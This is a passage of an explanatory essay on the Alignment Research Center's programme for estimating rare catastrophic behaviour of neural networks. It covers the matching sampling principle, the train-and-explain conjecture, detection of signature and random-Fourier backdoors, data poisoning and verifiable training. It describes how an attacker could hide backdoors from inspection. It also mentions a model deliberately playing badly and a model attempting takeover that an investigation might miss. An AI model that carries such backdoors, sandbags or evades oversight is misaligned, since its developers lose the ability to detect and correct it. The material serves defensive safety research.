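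Cumulant propagation might account for the check because it works from the weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that the check counts how many of 260 bits match and accepts only if they all do. Treating the bits as independent coin flips gives an acceptance probability of exactly 2⁻²⁶⁰. But a version that tracks only averages and covariances would treat the count as normal, with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of about 8. A count of 260 would then be 16 standard deviations above the mean, giving a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁸, which is over 10²⁰ times too high. Tracking the third-order cumulant wouldn't help, because the count's distribution is symmetric and that cumulant is therefore zero.

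An error of that size might not matter if the goal were only to notice the check, but it would matter when comparing the backdoor with a benign model's accidental failures, whose probability could fall between the two figures. A white-box undetectable construction would hide the check from this method too.

A more feasible experiment would use fine-tuned backdoors that respond to part of a trigger. Some of these should activate often enough for researchers to measure the true rate by brute force, as Wu and Hilton did. They could then test whether an estimator can find that rate with much less compute. The estimator would have to work on a trained language model, but cumulant propagation has guarantees only for random MLPs. Its developers list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and expect that solving either will probably require information about how the weights were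 chosen.

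## Guarantees stated relative to the training process

Knowing how someone chose a network's weights could help an estimator, because anyone with the key can easily find a hidden backdoor. An inspector who learns the secret vector s for a random Fourier network can calculate ⟨g, s⟩ for each hidden unit. The result is within 0.01 of a half-integer for every unit in a backdoored network, but for only about 2% of units in a clean one, so the probability that 20 clean units would all pass this test is around 10⁻³⁴. For the compressing first layer, the inspector multiplies the matrix by z and checks whether the result is nearly zero. For the obfuscated loan network, she uses the seed and the signing key to make a trigger and checks whether it changes the decision.

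All of this is consistent with the hiding theorems, which only cover observers without the key. Someone generated the key before planting the backdoor, so a record that goes back far enough contains it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concludes that information about training might make it possible to detect deceptive alignment even in an obfuscated network.

The comparison is looser for ordinary training, which has no key-holder. If a model learned to misbehave when shown the factors of RSA-2048, its training transcript (the full record of the run, including data, random seeds and intermediate weights) would not contain the factors, because nobody knows them. At best, it would show the model acquiring a check for them, which could reveal the second mode of behaviour without providing a trigger.

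### Watching structure appear

In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center, writing for himself rather than the organisation, described a plan in which software would monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the weights, and turn it into advice for an estimator. The developer would then train the model to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe. Winer's reason for starting during training is that the estimator needs information collected before someone could obfuscate the weights.

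Winer also has a reason that doesn't involve an adversary. Suppose a model has learned that some chemical would improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer, and no human knows this. An estimator without that fact could not recognise a plan to sell the chemical as catastrophic. Winer wants the estimator's advice to also include every fact the model learns. He thinks it would be infeasible to extract all these facts from the finished model, but probably possible from the training process.

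Monitoring the training process helps most clearly against a deliberate attacker, because a full record includes the readable program that existed before the attacker obfuscated it. In ordinary training, each step slightly changes a huge number of weights, so monitoring software would still have to recognise structure that emerges gradually.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests splitting trained weights into a structured part, which training selected to improve performance, and a random part. Methods for random networks could handle the random part. An estimator would identify the structured part from the record of training or of the attacker's choices.

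### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture about what such an estimator could achieve is called the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network with weights θ, combined with a catastrophe detector so that the output is a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center states it using the following quantities:

- M_θ(c, x) is the output. The input has two parts, a context c and some further random bits x.
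- μ(θ, c) is the average output over random x, which is the number to estimate.
- V(θ, c) is the variance of the output over random x.
- π is the explanation, and its length is at most a constant times the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time.
- G(θ, π, c, ε) is the estimate.

The principle says that every network architecture has an estimator G that works for all possible weights. For every θ, some short explanation π exists such that, for every ε, G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and

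average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(θ, c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(θ, c).

Both limits come from sampling. Averaging N independent outputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output, so with N = 1/ε² the error is ε²V. If a network outputs 1 on 30% of inputs and 0 on the rest, V is 0.21, and an estimator with time for 10,000 runs must have a typical error of at most about 0.0046.

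ARC also requires G to be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a crude analysis predicts that a network's average output is 0, and G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator with no other information would change the prediction only for the 100 inputs it had checked. With 20-bit inputs, there are about a million possible inputs, so its estimate would be around 0.0001. ARC believes that if the network does output 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists, but G can't use 1 as the output for unchecked inputs unless it is given that explanation.

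The context c prevents a trivial solution in which π contains the network's average output and G outputs that number. With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many to list in a short explanation, so π has to contain something more generally useful. The bound still covers only the average error over random contexts.

### Why an explanation might be as good as a sample

Sampling works well without any understanding of the network. To explain how a method that does not generalise from samples could perform as well, ARC begins with a logical circuit that takes 100 input bits. A crude calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that if a gap of that size is too large to be chance, something about the circuit's structure must account for it.

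One possibility is that different parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, consider

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃).

Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. G can use an explanation that includes this fact to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the 100 bits, and the circuit might output 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The explanation can then be that the other 90 bits don't matter, which lets G run the circuit once for each combination instead of drawing 10,000 samples. If G has time for only 512 combinations, it can count half of the rest as giving 1 and still do slightly better than sampling.

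Here the principle guarantees little more than sampling already provides. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. Any advantage over sampling for rare catastrophes would depend on that expectation being correct, since the principle doesn't guarantee it.

### Training and explaining together

A short explanation is useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, which specifies where π comes from. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed contains all the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), taking at most a constant times as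 long as T. The error bound becomes

average over c and s of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − μ(T(s), c))² ≤ ε² × average over c and s of V(T(s), c).

G's running time has the same limit as before. One can think of E as running alongside T and extending the explanation whenever T adds structure to the weights. The original version is a special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can choose the worst possible weights and E the most helpful explanation.

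If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the total computation doubles. ARC would consider that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant factor, so an E that took 1,000 times as long as T would satisfy it, even though it would be impractical to run on a large model.

Averaging over seeds also permits some large errors. Suppose a typical training run produces a model that fails on one input in a million, and G has time to run the model a million times. The average squared error must be at most about 10⁻¹². G could meet this limit and still report 0 for a model that fails on one input in 1,000, as long as at most about one training run in a million produces such a model. That may be acceptable for an honest developer, who would be very unlikely to get such a model.

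A malicious trainer could try millions of seeds and keep the worst model. A guarantee that holds on average over seeds would not cover that model. But the whole search counts as a training algorithm, so the conjecture implies that a different E that follows every attempt could account for the selection. The defender would need a record of the entire search as well as the final run.

### A signature backdoor under the guarantee

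The signature backdoor illustrates what E could contribute. A malicious T uses part of its seed to generate a signing key and a verification key, trains the loan classifier, and attaches the signature check. E has the same seed, so it can repeat the key generation and obtain both keys. Its explanation could record the following:

- the position of the check in the network and the verification key it uses
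- the signing key
- the probability of about 2⁻²⁶⁰ that a natural input passes the check
- the fact that any input that passes gets the decision encoded in the bit y

With these notes, G would add 2⁻²⁶⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹, to the failure probability it had worked out for the rest of the network, but the principle doesn't require this. If the original classifier never fails and G has time for a million runs, the bound allows a typical error of 7 × 10⁻⁴³. An estimate of 0 is well within that, so E could leave the backdoor out of its notes. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about a combination lock. A random combination is so unlikely to open the lock that a guess of zero is already extremely accurate, although it takes no work and uses no observations.

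The estimate changes once the distribution D includes triggers. If triggers make up a share q of the inputs and always cause a failure, the failure probability is almost exactly q. The table shows what the bound requires when G has time for a million runs.

| Share of inputs that are triggers | True failure probability | Typical error allowed | Does an estimate of 0 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁴³ | Yes |
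| One in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| One in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | No |

In the last row, G has to account for the backdoor, but sampling would also find it within a few thousand runs. In the middle row, sampling would probably miss the backdoor, and the principle allows G to miss it too. An estimator that used E's notes could give the right answer in every row by reading q from the description of D. The bound doesn't guarantee this, so ARC needs its estimators to do much better than sampling on the rare events that matter most.

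With the signing key from the notes, a tester can also build a distribution that contains triggers. The tester could sign some applications, confirm that the network approves them, and then retrain the network or remove the check.

### Explanations that nobody can check

The principle doesn't require G to verify that π is true. In some cases verification would be infeasible, because the network's behaviour results from how someone selected it.

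Suppose each setting of the weights gives a random function with 1,024 possible inputs, and T tries a million settings and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. A random function outputs 1 on half its inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best of a million will typically reach about 57.6%, with the extra 7.6 points due to selection rather than to any structure in the function.

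An estimator with time for 100 runs could check 100 inputs and assume that half of the others give 1. Its estimate would be off by about 7 percentage points, whereas ordinary sampling would typically be off by 5. An algorithm E that had followed the search could report that T kept the best of a million settings. G would then start from 57.6% and usually be within half a percentage point. But G can't confirm the report without checking many more inputs. The Alignment Research Center accepts that in such cases G must use E's report without confirming it.

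ARC considered a version of the principle with verifiable explanations. That version would have to multiply the time allowed to G by the length of θ, to make up for how thoroughly someone might have searched for unusual weights. For a network with a trillion weights, that means at least a trillion times as much computation, so ARC prefers to leave explanations unverified.

As a result, the guarantee depends on who ran E. A developer who trains a model and runs E on the same computers can rely on the explanation, but a customer who receives both the model and the explanation from a seller they don't trust can't, because the seller could have made up the explanation.

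### A partial result for two-layer networks

The Alignment Research Center has made progress on one case that involves training. The network has n₀ inputs, a single very wide hidden layer of n₁ units, and one output. Its first-layer weights W are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the vector v of n₁ second-layer weights.

ARC divides the problem into two parts. It first asks for an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, matches sampling for every v, including one an attacker chose, with errors averaged over the random W. It then assumes that gradient descent trained v to imitate some target function, and asks for a fast algorithm that can produce the explanation from the full training transcript.

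Cumulant propagation, the method that worked for wide random networks, isn't expected to work here. It ignores the more complicated correlations between units, which are small when all the weights are random. A well-chosen v can combine the hidden units so that the ignored correlations dominate the output.

ARC instead approximates the value just before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs, and puts the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The coefficients form one table per degree, with n₀ᵈ entries for degree d. With 10 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, an explanation as long as v has room for every table up to degree 4, which together have 11,111 entries. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn the tables while training adjusts v.

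G must then use the tables to calculate the average output, which involves an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough to approximate the sum. When ARC described the work in 2025, it was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

This narrow setting excludes the random Fourier backdoor because ARC assumes that the first layer is truly random. In that backdoor, the attacker tampers with the first layer and trains the second honestly.

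### Christiano's two bets

Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the programme depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that people can find explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

Christiano supports the first bet with the record of mathematics and physics. People often run a computation and get a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of a table. In nearly every case, they have eventually understood the system well enough that their calculations roughly matched the result. Language models are the obvious exception. Christiano can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but he can't predict the rate by analysing the model. He expects that language models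 differ from the other systems only in size and complexity.

The Alignment Research Center has turned this belief into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit is special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none of them did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a special circuit looks like an extremely unlikely coincidence.

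ARC conjectures that some efficient checking algorithm can recognise the reason. For every special circuit, some reasonably short piece of advice should make the algorithm accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice should make it accept. If the algorithm had to reject every circuit that isn't special, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

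Even a proof would not show that the advice can be found efficiently, which is the riskier bet. Christiano's overall estimate of about 10% is much lower than the odds on either bet because his most ambitious goals also require ARC to extend its methods, in time, to models trained on real-world data.

Christiano has described how a successful estimator would handle a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. It would give a lower probability of winning in those games, because the explanation would cover whatever mechanism made the program lose, but it would never report that the program wasn't trying. For a model attempting to take over, the developer could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong, and the estimated probability should jump when the attempt begins. He concedes that this fails if the model could take over in a way that an investigation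 would miss.

### Whether explaining costs more than training

ARC's earlier article *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Its optimistic argument starts from blind search. If an explanation is no longer than the model, trying every possible explanation takes no more attempts than trying every possible model. The same reasoning could apply to a search that improves the model in small steps, provided each small change to the model requires only an equally small change to the explanation.

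The assumption about length can fail. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining why two distant cells tend to be on together might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules.

ARC replies with the example of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can produce such correlations. Gliders have a noticeable effect only if they often arise from random starting positions, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the model does should find them about as often as they appear. The explanation is longer than the rules, but finding it takes no more computation than running the simulation. ARC acknowledges that it has neither a strong argument that finding an explanation is always computationally feasible nor a compelling counterexample.

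Real training uses gradients rather than blind search. Gradients indicate how to improve billions of weights at once, and nobody has shown that an explanation would improve as smoothly. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC was prepared to abandon any method that scaled worse than training. He also thinks that if the programme fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

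Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a trained deep network, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't produced one even for the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal of its contest with ARC. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag".

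### Networks from somewhere else

The weights of an open model usually come without a training transcript, and even if the developer provides one, the user has little reason to trust it. The user could run E during any further training, but the explanation would cover only what that training added, not any backdoor already in the weights.

ARC's approach is better suited to companies that train their own models and worry about deceptive alignment. These companies control the computers, have the data and random seeds, and want to know whether the model is deceptive. The worst-case theorems still apply in full to a downloaded model unless its original developer cooperates.

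An attacker can also generate the keys before training and put only the verification key in the training code. This hardly matters for an undisguised signature check, because E could still read the check and record how rarely natural inputs pass it. Early preparation matters more when finding the backdoor requires the secret. With random Fourier features, the attacker could prepare the layered weights before training and present them as freshly drawn random numbers. A transcript that began with those numbers would look normal.

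The train-and-explain conjecture doesn't solve this problem, even if it is true. The conjecture is only that a suitable E exists for every T. An E with the attacker's secret written into its code would qualify, but only the attacker could write it. A defender needs a practical way to construct E from T, or a record that goes back to the creation of the key.

Poisoned data raises a related difficulty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs to learn some facts about the world by sampling, such as how often users ask for help with homework. ARC's Winer considers this safe because nothing has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training may have optimised a model to do so. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone has optimised the data to fool people.

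If an attacker adds examples containing a trigger phrase, the transcript includes the phrase, and E may detect the model learning it. If the examples carry digital signatures instead, the transcript includes some valid triggers but not the signing key. However, a model that learns only from examples would have to learn to verify signatures from them. Kaneko's result on poisoned labels suggests that an attacker who can change only the labels can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. The triggers that are hardest to discover may therefore also be the hardest to plant through data.

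### Making training verifiable

A customer who can't watch training could ask the seller to prove that it followed the agreed procedure, an option Goldwasser and colleagues discuss in their 2022 paper. Cryptographers have designed proof systems in which one party performs a long computation and convinces another that the result is correct. The customer can check the proof with much less work than repeating the computation, and would almost certainly reject a false proof.

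The proof must also cover the random numbers, because tampering with them is enough to plant the random Fourier backdoor. A customer who doesn't want to supply them could ask the seller to prove that it drew them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest having several servers generate them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol.

In a typical coin-flipping protocol, each server picks a random string and publishes a sealed version that it can't change. All the servers then reveal their strings and add them bit by bit. A dishonest server has to choose its string before seeing the others, so one honest server is enough to make the total random.

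If the training algorithm and data are agreed and the random numbers are trustworthy, a valid proof that the seller followed the procedure would rule out backdoors that depend on tampering with the random numbers or adding something to the network. The seller could not attach a signature check, because the agreed algorithm doesn't include one, or prepare the Fourier weights, because the seller would no longer choose them. The proof would not rule out poisoned data that the customer had accepted, or deceptive alignment that arose from following the procedure honestly.

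This kind of verification could also help with explanations that nobody can check. A seller could run E alongside T and prove that it had run both correctly. The customer would then have reason to trust the explanation without checking its accuracy directly. This would require a working E, which doesn't yet exist for deep networks.

The amount of work required is another obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, although they hope the technology will improve. Proving that E ran correctly would add to that work.

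Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem more serious when the seller also designs the training algorithm, but they left this case for future work. A proof that the seller followed its own algorithm gives the customer little assurance if the algorithm contains the backdoor. The train-and-explain conjecture is meant to cover this case because it applies to every training algorithm, including malicious ones. However, the customer would still need an E that could handle any secrets the seller had built into the code.
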